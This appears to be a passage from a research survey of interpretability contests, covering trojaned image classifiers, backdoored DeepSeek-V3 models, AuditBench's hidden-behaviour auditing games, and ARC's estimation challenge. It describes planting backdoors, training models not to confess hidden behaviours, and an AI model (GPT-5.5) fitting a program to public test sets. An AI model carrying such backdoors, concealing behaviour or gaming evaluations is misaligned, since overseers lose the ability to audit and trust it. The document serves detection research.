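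answer 1 if a(x) + b(y) > s and c(x) + d(y) > t

Here a, b, c and d are lists with one memorised value for each number, s and t are thresholds, and the MLP computes the "and". The lists hold about 450 values in total, and the test matches the full network on 91.5% of pairs.

The two researchers argued that nobody could recover Casper's rule from the weights because the network hadn't learned it. They said the network had memorised the training pairs in compressed form and filled in the gaps. Casper accepted this and paid, but marked the challenge as solved with an asterisk because the entry didn't contain the rule. Casper would also have liked to know why the network's mistakes cluster near the curved boundaries between the two labels, but didn't see much room for a better solution.

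Casper knew what had produced the labels but not what the network had learned from them, and a mechanistic explanation has to be right only about what the network learned. An entrant who guessed the five steps would therefore have matched the answer key but been wrong about the network.

Casper concluded that if networks mostly fill in gaps between memorised examples, researchers should expect little progress in thoroughly explaining larger networks on tasks that were not chosen for convenience. One tiny network is weak evidence for that, especially since a network has little to gain from learning anything neater when the rule is as arbitrary as this one. But the result counts against assuming that there is always a simple program to find.

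### Trojans in an image classifier

Casper's next contest ran from September 2023 to March 2024 and used a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The organisers had planted 16 trojans in the classifier, each of which made it give a particular wrong answer when a picture contained a trigger.

| Kind of trigger | Example | Wrong answer | How often it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji pasted onto the picture | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
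| Style | The whole picture redrawn in a jaguar style | Vizsla, a breed of dog | 98.1% |
| Natural feature | A fork in the scene | Cicada | 30.8% |

Half of the $8,000 was for helping people recognise 12 triggers that the organisers had already disclosed. Entrants submitted ten machine-made images or captions for each trigger, and 100 online workers tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and the best result before the contest was 49%. The other $4,000 was for naming four secret triggers by any method, at $1,000 each.

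In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) reported that a team led by Jieun Yun set a record on the main task. Five entries guessed the secret triggers.

| Secret trigger | Wrong answer it causes | Entries that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 5 of 5 |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 4 of 5 |
| Carrot | Drum | 3 of 5 |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 3 of 5 |

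Yun's team and Angus Nicolson found all four. Yun's team trained an image generator to make patches that fooled the classifier into giving the target answer. Nicolson's method, which took third place according to *TextCAVs* (2024), works with words. It uses a model trained on both text and images to turn a word such as "carrot" into a direction v in the classifier's activations. The classifier's sensitivity to that word, for a given answer, is

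v · ∇(score of the answer)

where ∇ stands for the gradient, taken here with respect to the activations. Nicolson looked for words that mattered much more to the trojaned classifier than to a clean one.

Yun's method also used a comparison with a clean classifier, which would not be available for a network that picked up a fault during ordinary training. The contest didn't require anyone to explain how a trojan works inside the network, so it tested debugging tools more than explanations.

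Across the contest and their earlier study, Casper and colleagues found that at least one method revealed each patch and natural-feature trigger to people, but style triggers remained hard to find. They couldn't tell whether the tools had missed the styles or workers can't recognise a style from the tools' pictures. They call finding trojans a basic sanity check for interpretability tools, since real faults may be quite different.

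### A network built by hand

In February 2025 the trading firm Jane Street published a neural network as a puzzle. The network output 0 for almost every input, including "vegetable dog", and solvers had to work out what it did. One standard approach is to choose a different output and adjust the input step by step to produce it. This fails when nearly every small change still gives 0, because the results don't show which changes bring the input closer. Jane Street wasn't sure that anyone could solve the puzzle, and invited those who did to apply for a job.

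The firm later described how a university student called Alex solved it. Alex saw that all the weights were whole numbers, which meant that somebody had designed the network instead of training it. The last two layers compare 16 numbers with 16 stored ones. For each pair, where v is the computed number and x is the stored one, they work out

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

This is 1 if v equals x and 0 for any other whole number. For example, if v is x + 3, it is 2 − 6 + 4 = 0. The network adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so its output is 1 only if all 16 numbers match.

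That left about 2,500 layers of weights to explain. Alex spent hours tracing connections without finding a readable circuit, then tried to solve the network as one large system of equations. Alex merged units that only passed a value along, which cut the network from about 2 million units to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish. Alex then worked out the largest value each unit could take, which made it possible to use a solver for true-or-false problems. That solver reduced the network to 20,000 variables and then made no further progress.

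Alex then reasoned that a designer who wanted to defeat this kind of search would use a function that is hard to run backwards. An obvious candidate was a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of numbers and gives no practical way to recover the text. The layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks, which fitted this idea. Alex fed in some text, computed several common hashes of it separately, and found that one of them, MD5, matched the activations just before the end of the network.

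Alex then found that the network gave the wrong hash for inputs longer than 32 characters. This looked like a deliberate weakness, so Alex spent two days matching neurons to the variables in MD5 and traced the error to the first seven layers. These layers should store an input's length in bits as a series of numbers below 256, so that 384 becomes 128, 1, 0, 0, but they stored 384, 0, 0, 0. The discovery didn't help reverse the hash, and when Alex wrote to the organisers, they replied that the bug was an accident.

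The answer was two lower-case English words separated by a space, as small hints in the puzzle suggested. Alex had already tried all 100 million pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words, but the answer required a longer list.

Reading the weights and activations gave Alex the stored hash, confirmed that the function was MD5 and exposed a bug the network's designers didn't know about. But the decisive idea came from guessing what a puzzle-maker would do, and nobody designs a language model's circuits as a puzzle. The network was also far tidier than most trained ones because it had whole-number weights and repeated blocks.

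Like the ten-line program that searches for whole numbers, this network can be fully explained without knowing what it will do. Knowing that it compares an MD5 hash with a stored value didn't reveal the matching input. If the designers had chosen 16 random bytes instead of two English words, there would have been about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities to try. Someone could hide the secret phrase in a tampered model in the same way. A full explanation would still show that the model was checking for a phrase, which is enough reason not to release it.

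Smaller puzzles of this kind appear regularly. In Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, modelled on an earlier monthly series by Callum McDougall, readers reverse-engineer small trained networks, such as one that counts the distinct symbols in a list of ten. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* uses a network that represents seven features of a text as directions and an eighth in some other way, which solvers have to identify. One reader of Casper's retrospective defended toy problems because they take few resources to attempt and isolate a single difficulty. Casper replied that relying on them had helped make the field unproductive.

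### Three backdoors in very large models

Jane Street's 2026 contest was much closer to the problem of a tampered language model. The firm trained hidden behaviours into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and into a smaller warm-up model. Entrants could download the weights of all four. They could also prompt the large models and read their activations over the internet.

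*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by one of the entrants, gives the official results. About 15 people found the warm-up model's trigger, the first 15 digits of π, which made the model recite the golden ratio in words. Three people fully solved the first large model. Its backdoor made it work out the next board when the prompt was a starting board for the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. Nobody fully identified the other two backdoors.

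Successful entrants subtracted the original model's public weights from the altered ones. For the warm-up model, they then exaggerated the difference:

W(α) = W_original + α(W_altered − W_original)

Setting α to 0 gives the original model and setting it to 1 gives the altered one. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* reports that the model began reciting the golden ratio without any trigger when α was about 5, and produced gibberish when it was 10.

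Running this on a model with 671 billion parameters was too expensive for that entrant, who had spent weeks on prompts and activations without success. On the last day, the entrant found the main directions in the weight differences and listed the tokens closest to them. In three early layers of the first model, many of these tokens contained the letter O and full stops. Google's Gemini model suggested the Game of Life, and simple checks supported this. The first model computed the next board correctly for grids of O's and full stops but not for a grid of X's, while the second model only described the pattern.

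Other entrants were confident but wrong. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) described six weeks of work with more than 5,000 logged tests and announced solutions to all three large models. It identified the first model's trigger as the date October 2025, which reliably made the model agree to write "I hate you" 100 times. Changing the month or year removed the effect. One reader replied that Kruger had completely solved the challenge. The answer key showed that Kruger was wrong about all three models, and Kruger posted a frank correction. The effect was ordinary role-play by a model that tends to go along with its instructions. Kruger had found the O's and dots while analysing the weights, but had discarded them as noise in favour of English words such as "October".

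*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes a more careful attempt that still went wrong. In the third model, three different methods all pointed to the token "REF". The team also found prompts that made the model repeat it endlessly, and could not get the same result from the original DeepSeek-V3. Using the same approach, it concluded that the first model's hidden behaviour was to repeat "ODE", which has nothing to do with the Game of Life. Agreement between several methods is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, since they can all pick up the same side effect of training.

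### Auditing games

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran auditing games on a large scale. Investigators in these games searched for a behaviour hidden in a language model. The paper compares investigators who could see inside the model with those who could only talk to it.

Researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They trained each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations that displayed it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which made 56 models. The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded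 if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Needs access to the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many openings for the model to continue as plain text | No | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up many chats in which the model writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the first words of many of the model's replies | No | 51.6% |
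| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tools that used the models' internals did better than honesty steering, but none did as well as the three that used a helper model. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents, with the weaker training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with conversations, these tools made almost no difference. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model.

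Looking inside a model may still be useful. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced informative evidence that the agent didn't use, couldn't separate from noise or failed to turn into a correct guess. A stronger investigator might do better with the same tools. Access to the model's internals did help the auditor in Anthropic's game with natural language autoencoders.

AuditBench and the Jane Street contest also used very different hidden behaviours. Flattery shows up in ordinary conversation, so an investigator who asks enough varied questions will probably see it. The Game of Life behaviour appears only when the prompt is a grid of O's and dots, which hardly anyone would type by chance. Access to the internals seems to matter most when the trigger is rare, and rare triggers are also what worry people who want full explanations.

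How organisers plant a behaviour can matter as much as which tool the auditor uses. With the best tool, the agent succeeded on 86.6% of the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but the gains on models trained with conversations were modest. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similar problem in 163 models with planted medical biases. The more often a model put its bias into words, the better an auditor without internal access tended to do (a correlation of 0.79). A high score in an auditing game may therefore mean only that the organisers planted something the model readily talks about.

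### Are planted answers too simple?

Critics object that planted answers are easier to find than anything ordinary training produces. Organisers tend to plant things they can describe in a sentence, and planting often leaves traces. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that in Jane Street's large models, a single direction accounted for 60–83% of the change in one set of attention weights. Entrants could find that direction only because the original model was public, which let them subtract its weights. A behaviour that a model learns gradually along with everything else leaves no separate change to isolate in this way, and may not have a short description either.

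However, planted answers can be very hard to find, as the two unsolved DeepSeek models show. A planted backdoor is also a realistic test if the danger is that an attacker has tampered with a model. The objection is much stronger when a sponsor wants to know how a model does arithmetic or why it sometimes lies.

The main argument for planted answers is that without them, nobody can tell a true explanation from a merely plausible one. Kruger's entry supports this. It had a clear trigger, a repeatable effect and controls, and it convinced at least one reader. In the image contest, one entrant guessed that boxing gloves were the trigger for "punching bag", which is more believable than the correct answer, a potted plant.

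The reply is a persuasive reason to test tools on planted answers before trusting them elsewhere, but it doesn't show that a tool that passes will also work on behaviour nobody planted. Failure is usually more informative than success, because a method that can't find a simple planted rule is unlikely to cope with more complicated behaviour. There are exceptions, however. Failure to reverse MD5, for example, is little evidence against a tool meant for trained networks.

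Organisers also don't always know exactly what their own models do. Casper's transformer hadn't learned Casper's rule, Jane Street's hand-built network had a bug, and the warm-up model often responded to any mention of π instead of only its first 15 digits. Organisers who judge entries against an answer key can also count a true discovery as a mistake. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that starting the prompt with "Current year: 2025." repeatedly made the first large model write code that stored passwords insecurely. That wasn't the planted backdoor, but a developer would still want to know about it.

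Organisers could make such contests more demanding by keeping the original weights secret and including some models with nothing planted in them. All of Jane Street's models had backdoors, so an entrant could claim that every model had one without being wrong. If five of ten models were untouched, an entrant who guessed would have a 1 in 252 chance of picking the right five.

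## The contest to predict a network's outputs from its weights

Contest organisers can measure the right answer instead of planting one in a network. In May 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Entrants write a program that receives a network's weights and estimates the network's average outputs. The organisers get the true averages by running each network on roughly a billion random inputs. The program has only enough computing power for about 65,000 runs, so deducing something from the weights should help. The organisers ask for the same kind of mechanistic estimate as in AlgZoo, but the contest's networks are untrained and much larger.

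### The task and the score

Each network is an MLP in which every layer has the same width n:

h(0) = X

h(ℓ) = ReLU(W(ℓ) h(ℓ−1)), for ℓ = 1, …, L

The input X is a list of n independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The organisers draw every weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. For each output i, the program has to estimate E[hᵢ(L)], its average over all possible inputs.

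The score for each network is

mean squared error × max(0.1, C/B)

where C is the computation the program used, B is the budget, and lower is better. (AIcrowd originally set the floor at 0.5 instead of 0.1.) A program that exceeds the budget gets the score it would have earned by answering zero for every output.

Under this formula, using more of the budget does not improve the score of plain sampling. Halving the number of samples doubles the expected error and halves the compute, so the score stays the same until C/B reaches the floor. Improving the score requires samples that use less compute or provide more information, or a different method.

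AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) show that the networks changed between rounds.

| | Warm-up | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width × layers | 256 × 8 | 256 × 32 | 1,024 × 16 |
| Closed | June | 10 August | 17 October |
| Arithmetic operations allowed per network | 68 billion | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
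| Prizes for the best scores | None | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Prize for the best algorithmic contribution | None | $10,000 | $20,000 |

### Why the networks had learned nothing

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ultimately wants estimates of this kind for trained AI systems, but AlgZoo showed that they are hard to get even for tiny trained networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a bet that researchers can first learn to analyse random networks and then adapt their methods to each step of training.

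ARC's researchers have also argued that a trained network keeps much of the disorder of a random one. Someone explaining a behaviour often finds many small effects that combine in no clear pattern, and can't tell whether they matter. A good theory of random networks would help with these effects. Random networks also had a practical advantage, because with trained ones entrants could have used large amounts of computing power before the contest to fit a predictor to thousands of examples.

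The drawback is that a random network has no behaviour anyone wants explained. Even a perfect entry would only be a tool for later work on explaining what models do.

ARC allowed any method, including sampling, because it wants whatever works best, though it strongly expected the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling. It also encouraged entrants to use AI. A contest with a single clear score suits AI systems, which can try many changes and keep the ones that help. ARC wasn't sure it could learn anything general from programs written mostly by AI, but thought the experiment worthwhile.

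### One layer by hand

One family of methods works out how the random input spreads through the network, layer by layer. Take a network with two inputs and these two units in its first layer:

p = ReLU(x₁)

q = ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)

Before the ReLU, each unit has a standard normal distribution. After it, each has a mean of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and a variance of about 0.341. The two units share the input x₁, so they tend to rise together, and their covariance is about 0.180. These figures are exact apart from rounding.

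Now add a unit in the second layer, r = ReLU(2p − q). The average of 2p − q is 0.399, and its variance is

4 × 0.341 + 0.341 − 4 × 0.180 ≈ 0.99

The next step is an approximation. The program treats 2p − q as if it were normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and uses the formula

E[ReLU] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where φ is the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. This gives 0.627. The true average of r is 0.521, so the estimate is about 20% too high.

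The error arises because p and q are each zero half the time, so 2p − q is not normal. A unit that sums 256 inputs is much closer to normal, but small errors remain and build up over the layers. To reduce these errors, ARC also tracks higher cumulants, numbers that describe a distribution's shape. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third order and above are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the actual distribution is from normal.

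*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* proves that, for a fixed number of layers, ARC's best algorithm reaches a sufficiently small error about n times faster than sampling, where n is the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and ARC's researchers also tested the method with ReLU. At a width of 256, it beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it began to do worse than sampling once the researchers tracked fourth-order cumulants.

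The method did especially well on rare events. The researchers estimated how often a unit's value would exceed 3, using only as much computation as 5,695 samples would need. For events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, the typical error was under 30%. Drawing that many samples would give about a 1% chance of seeing such an event even once. This result is the closest to ARC's concern about rare failures, but nobody has yet shown that it carries over to trained networks.

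### Sampling with less noise

The other family of methods runs the network, but on carefully chosen inputs. Eight random inputs would give an estimate of r that is typically off by about 0.31, and much of this error is avoidable.

skibidi toilet (2026), in *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, and several other entrants used the fact that doubling the input to one of these networks doubles every activation. The average output is therefore the average length of the input, which has an exact formula, times the average output over all directions. For two inputs the average length is about 1.253. If we run the small network on eight directions spaced 45 degrees apart, five of the outputs are zero and the others are 1.4, 0.424 and 1.414. The estimate is

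1.253 × (1.4 + 0.424 + 1.414) / 8 ≈ 0.507

which is within 3% of the true 0.521.

Spreading directions evenly is harder in 256 dimensions, but mathematicians already had a good design. It consists of 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions, plus the opposite of each direction, for a total of 66,048. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used this design and reported a score 4.2 times better than that of plain sampling.

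### Deduction stalls in the first round

The fullest public account of the first round is *A Technique Census of Phase 1* by jamesrahenry (2026), an entrant who used AI to help digest the other write-ups. The census covers only methods that people chose to publish.

Deducing outputs from the weights worked less well as networks got deeper. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that one entrant found the gain from ARC's own third-order method fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32, where the method was also unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory. Methods that carried only means and covariances scored about 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ at best, which was worse than the roughly 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ from plain sampling (lower is better). *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes an entry that began with an analytic method, then switched to improved sampling and scored 23 times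 better.

One difficulty is that an error in the estimated means stays the same size as it passes through a layer, so the errors from all 32 layers accumulate, though some cancel. When one entrant replaced the estimated variances in a program with the true ones, the program's answer became 8.5 times worse, because its other settings had been compensating for the wrong variances. Accurate predictions therefore don't guarantee that an explanation is correct. Several wrong steps may offset one another, and correcting one of them can make the predictions worse.

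The table compares the scores of some first-round entries, in units of 10⁻⁷. These scores come from the public leaderboard and the survey, not from the final evaluation.

| Entry | Method | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Random inputs | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| skye_nygaard | Evenly spread directions | 2.4 | 1.55 |
| Team Puffi, score entry | Evenly spread directions, corrected by deduction | 1.9 | 0.91 |
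| Team Puffi, mechanistic entry | Deduction from the weights | 26.6 | 16.5 |
| ednacob | Unpublished | 0.36 | 0.18 |

Team Puffi's score entry shows that deduction could still help. The program estimated the ninth layer's averages from the weights, compared them with the averages from its samples, and used the difference to correct the final answer. This correction cut the error by 17.6%.

### Studying the meter

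The results of a contest over efficiency depend on how the organisers count computation. AIcrowd supplied flopscope, a library that counts each arithmetic operation a program performs. In the first round, programs could also compute outside the library, and AIcrowd converted the time this took into operations at an unfavourable rate. ARC warned from the start that people could hack the counter.

Entrants studied the compute counter almost as closely as the networks. One found that unmetered steps took 0.4% of a program's running time but made up 12% of the compute assigned to it. Another, mliston, found that the counter included one function's multiplications but not its additions, which roughly doubled the number of samples a program could use within its compute limit. mliston reported the bug and didn't select the entry that relied on it.

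AIcrowd also changed its scoring during the round so that 64-bit numbers counted twice as much as 32-bit ones. This raised the score of the entry described in one *Phase 1 write-up* from 9.97 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.77 × 10⁻⁶, though its method was the same.

Some scores looked suspiciously good. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed to an entry that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private test network but varying amounts on the public ones, which could mean its author had tailored it to the public set. AIcrowd replied that it would award the prizes based only on scores on new networks that no entrant had seen. Two other entries later disappeared from the leaderboard without a public explanation. Their errors were far lower than any published method could explain.

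In *Phase 1 submission selection & Phase 2 Launch date* (2026), AIcrowd tried to distinguish honest use of unmetered time from attempts to hide computation in it, and promised to review disputed entries individually. For the second round, AIcrowd replaced these judgements with a simpler rule that all computation had to go through flopscope and a program could spend at most 0.4 seconds per network on everything else.

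### A shape that favours deduction

Variations on sampling tended to do best in the first round, so the organisers made the second round's networks wider and shallower to make cumulant methods more competitive.

ARC's theory suggests how much difference this makes. The researchers conjecture that when their method tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ times the variance of a single run. For K = 3, (L/n)ᴷ is 1/512 for the first round's networks and 1/262,144 for the second's. A plain sampler that uses the whole budget has a squared error of about 1/65,000 of that variance in both rounds. The comparison is rough because the constant is unknown, but it fits the results of both rounds.

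On 10 September, 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, reported that deduction beat sampling about 200-fold on the new networks. 504aldo, a one-person team in about tenth place, had started from ARC's third-order method, which in its original form would have cost 3.7 times the budget. The main improvements were these:

- Rearranging the calculation so that it fitted the budget, without changing the result.
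- Approximating most of the fourth-order information as a multiple of the covariances, with one number per layer. This roughly halved the error.
- Compressing what the program remembers about earlier layers, and multiplying matrices by a faster method. Together these cut the cost from about half the budget to a quarter.

This is strong evidence that deduction can beat sampling on some networks with millions of weights, but weaker evidence about networks in general, because the organisers had picked a shape that suited their method. The shape isn't unrealistic, though, since Llama 3.1 8B is even wider for its depth, with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. Unlike the contest networks, Llama also has attention blocks and trained weights.

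### Who published, and when

Most of the best first-round methods remained secret. One entrant examined 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than the entrant's own. Nearly all of those 864 were undocumented. In jamesrahenry's view, the score prizes encouraged entrants to keep their methods secret, while the contribution prizes encouraged them to publish.

In the second round, the entrant 504aldo gave up on catching the leaders and released the code five weeks before the deadline. The leaders had lower errors with about 60% as much compute, and 504aldo admitted to not knowing how they did it. A reader soon counted 13 exact copies of 504aldo's code under other people's accounts.

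The contribution prize gave entrants with poor scores a reason to write up their work. Under the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), the prize would go to the method that most improved the center's understanding, with preference given to new mechanistic ideas that made a large difference to the score. Team Puffi submitted the mechanistic entry in the table for this prize, although it scored 18 times worse than the team's other entry (*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*).

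However, entrants could compete for the contribution prize without publishing, by emailing their report to the organisers. Those who posted it on the forum could also win community prizes, typically of $500 to $5,000. Reports were due a week after programs, so entrants could wait to post until their rivals could no longer use what they wrote. Fourteen write-ups appeared between 14 and 18 August, after the first round had closed.

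Other entrants did benefit from what had been made public. pranay212 combined one team's way of skipping inactive neurons with a set of evenly spread directions, and achieved a lower error than any earlier published entry. In the second round, one entrant changed a single setting in 504aldo's code, gained 14 places and explained the change in a reply. Another reader tried and failed to confirm the fourth-order shortcut, which led 504aldo to correct the description of what the shortcut approximates.

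### What AI-written entries added

Claude wrote every line of 504aldo's program, while 504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments. The published log lists 25 failed ideas, each with a measurement. Their work produced the fast improvement on a clear score that ARC had hoped for. The fourth-order shortcut could also be a general insight, which ARC was less sure of getting. But nobody knows why the shortcut works, and 504aldo marked the AI's explanation as unvalidated, as ARC asks in its guidelines.

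Other reports were less encouraging. keenanpepper, who listed Claude Opus 5 as a co-author, ran about 90 experiments on a program built around a learned component. The component used 61% of the program's compute, but deleting it barely changed the predictions. Another entrant found that GPT-5.5 had fitted a program to the public test networks. andrei_bulzan suggested that so many entrants arrived at similar designs partly because they were taking advice from similar AI models.

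### Results still to come

As of early December 2026, the organisers do not appear to have published final results for either round. One participant expected them to name the second round's winners on 15 November. The organisers plan a report on the methods and a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference on 11 and 12 December.

ARC has not yet given a full assessment either. In July it still expected cumulant methods to beat improved sampling in the long run, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026). It was also exploring how to handle deeper networks, whose activations vary mostly along a few directions, by spending more computation on those directions. Prizewinners must release their code under an open-source licence or give up the money, so the leading methods may become public once the organisers announce the results.

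## Open-ended prizes and proposals for larger ones

ARC could rank the programs in its contest by formula because it had reduced the task to estimating numbers. Nobody has a comparable formula for scoring explanations of a large model, so sponsors who want such explanations have mostly relied on people's judgement. This gives entrants more freedom, but they can't work out in advance what will win.

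### Martian's $1 million

Martian, which also does its own interpretability research, offered its $1 million in grants and awards for outside work, with applications due by 1 February 2026. The company wants researchers to fix four faults in current explanations:

- They don't generalise. Most findings hold only for the narrow data on which researchers tested them. Martian compares this with engineering, where people can build a bridge without Newton's laws but won't learn to make an engine by building more bridges.
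- They aren't useful. Engineers rely on few interpretability tools, and simpler methods are often better at steering models or detecting harmful intent.
- They are incomplete, as with a circuit that covers only one sentence template.
- They don't scale. Tracing a circuit by hand takes a great deal of work even in a tiny model, and most methods don't suit reasoning models.

The programme focuses on models that write computer code, partly because code has an exact meaning. Suppose a researcher thinks that a model keeps track of whether each variable in a program holds a number or a piece of text. The rules of the programming language determine the variable's type, so the researcher can change the type and check whether the supposed representation changes with it. Martian also calls code generation the largest industrial use of language models, so a better tool would have customers. However,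 running the code only shows whether the model's program works, not whether an account of how the model wrote it is true.

Martian is especially wary of contests in which interpretability methods compete only with one another, because the best of several weak methods can look impressive and still be useless. It wants comparisons with the strongest simple method, such as a linear probe, a better prompt or further training. It also wants tests of whether an intervention leaves other behaviour unchanged, and tools that can take a known mechanism, such as GPT-2's name circuit, and find its counterpart in a larger model. A more political suggestion, borrowed from arms control, is that a company might prove its model lacks a dangerous capability without revealing how the model works.

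The awards depend on how much progress a paper could make on the four faults. There is no pass mark for a full explanation or for any single fault, so the judges have to decide whether a nearly complete account of a tiny model is worth more than a useful but partial account of a large one. Leo Gao and Neel Nanda, who both reviewed the call before Martian published it, might well rank those two entries in opposite orders, given their views on ambitious interpretability. A list of what Martian funded would show how the judges make this choice, but Martian does not appear to have published one as of early December 2026.

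### Earlier rewards for understanding

The Distill Prize, which began in 2018, rewarded people for explaining machine learning clearly. According to Distill, a legally separate online journal, each award was worth about $10,000. The prize started with $125,000, enough for 12 awards, from Chris Olah, Greg Brockman, Jeff Dean, DeepMind and the foundation Open Philanthropy. A committee chose the winners each year, and people could nominate others but not themselves.

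Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* cites a culture of "deeply and fully understanding how machine learning systems work" as one reason for the grant. But the prize was for finished work of any kind, so nobody had to define full understanding.

Olah tried to say so in 2021, in a call for grant proposals that he wrote for Open Philanthropy and that Bergal and Beckstead (2021) published as *Interpretability*. It set an "aspirational goal" of fully reverse-engineering a modern network and suggested three ways to define this:

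1. Someone has a theory of what every neuron does. For each neuron, they can show that if the theories about the previous layer are right, the weights produce what the theory about this neuron predicts.
2. Someone has a theory that explains every weight. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, the weights from a wheel detector to a car detector should be positive at the bottom and nowhere else, because cars have wheels at the bottom.
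3. Someone can write the weights by hand from the theory alone, without looking at the original, and get the same network.

Olah wrote that researchers had roughly met all three for the circuits that detect curves, which have about 50,000 weights. Measured by number of neurons, they had reverse-engineered about 30% of InceptionV1, a larger share than for any other model.

These definitions come much closer to setting a pass mark than anything in Martian's programme, but each would need more work before a judge could use it. The neuron-by-neuron test, like the component axioms for the 2-SAT solver, lets small errors add up across layers. Rebuilding a network by hand shows that someone knows how to do the task, but the network may do it differently. ARC's hand-built version of its 432-parameter network was right more often than the original and still didn't explain it. So a judge would have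 to check that the rebuilt network makes the same mistakes as the original.

Applicants for the grants needed a project that mapped weights to algorithms people can understand, worked on standard networks, could discover unexpected algorithms, and could plausibly lead to a full account without exponential growth in effort. They did not have to meet any of the definitions. The call gave priority to a rigorous understanding of a narrow part of a model over a looser understanding of the whole. Martian's programme, by contrast, lists narrow successes among the field's problems.

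### Proposals for larger prizes

No published proposal appears to offer a prize for explaining a large model's top behaviours. The closest was an idea from the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund that closed in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. Rethink Priorities, a research group, reported that the fund's list of problems worth a prize included "reverse engineering 100% of a neural network the size of GoogLeNet". GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, so the prize would have been for finishing the work that Olah considered 30% done. The 100% could refer to neurons, weights or behaviour.

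Policy institutes in Washington have made broader suggestions. In a submission to the US government, the Institute for Progress (2025) proposed a programme as ambitious as the Human Genome Project, with separate prizes for different parts of interpretability. It also proposed advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to purchase any product that meets stated criteria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends prizes, purchase commitments and tax credits. It acknowledges that nobody can yet rank AI systems by how interpretable they are, and that it may be too early for standard measures.

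The U.S. Senate's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025), a bill Maggie Hassan and Jim Banks introduced that December, would require the Department of Homeland Security to run at least one interpretability prize within 270 days of the bill becoming law. The work would have to be relevant to AI products that are on sale or in wide use. AIP's tracking page, *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, lists no action after the bill's introduction.

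Oscar Delaney considered much larger sums in *AI safety prizes* (July 2026), describing a possible grand prize for "solving alignment", which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

| Proposal | Sum | Who would judge | What would win |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund's idea | Not stated | Not stated | Reverse-engineering all of a network of GoogLeNet's size |
| Institute for Progress | Not stated | Not stated, though defence agencies could coordinate | New methods for finding circuits, visualising concepts or splitting networks into parts |
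| Federation of American Scientists | Not stated | Not stated, though federal agencies would run the programmes | Not stated |
| Senate bill | $10 million over five years, shared with a second competition on resisting attacks | The Secretary of Homeland Security would set the criteria | Broadly applicable principles, practical value and a good chance of leading to standards |
| Delaney's grand prize | Perhaps billions of dollars | A varied panel of AI safety researchers | The panel agrees with high certainty that alignment is solved |

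None of these sets a pass mark that a judge could test entries against. One of the bill's criteria is a forecast of how likely research is to lead to standards. The bill also defines interpretability partly as how well people understand how a model's outputs change with its inputs. An entrant could become good at predicting those changes without looking inside the model. Another Senate bill would be stricter about procedure. Congress Docket's *Prize competitions for artificial intelligence research and development* describes a plan for the National Science Foundation to publish success metrics and validation methods for each of its AI prizes, which could include prizes for interpretability.

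Delaney doubts anyone can write detailed technical criteria for solving alignment, so the grand prize would need a panel. But entrants would have to guess what would persuade its members. Rethink Priorities raised the same problem in 2022, saying that participants should know what a winning entry requires beyond the approval of a few named researchers.

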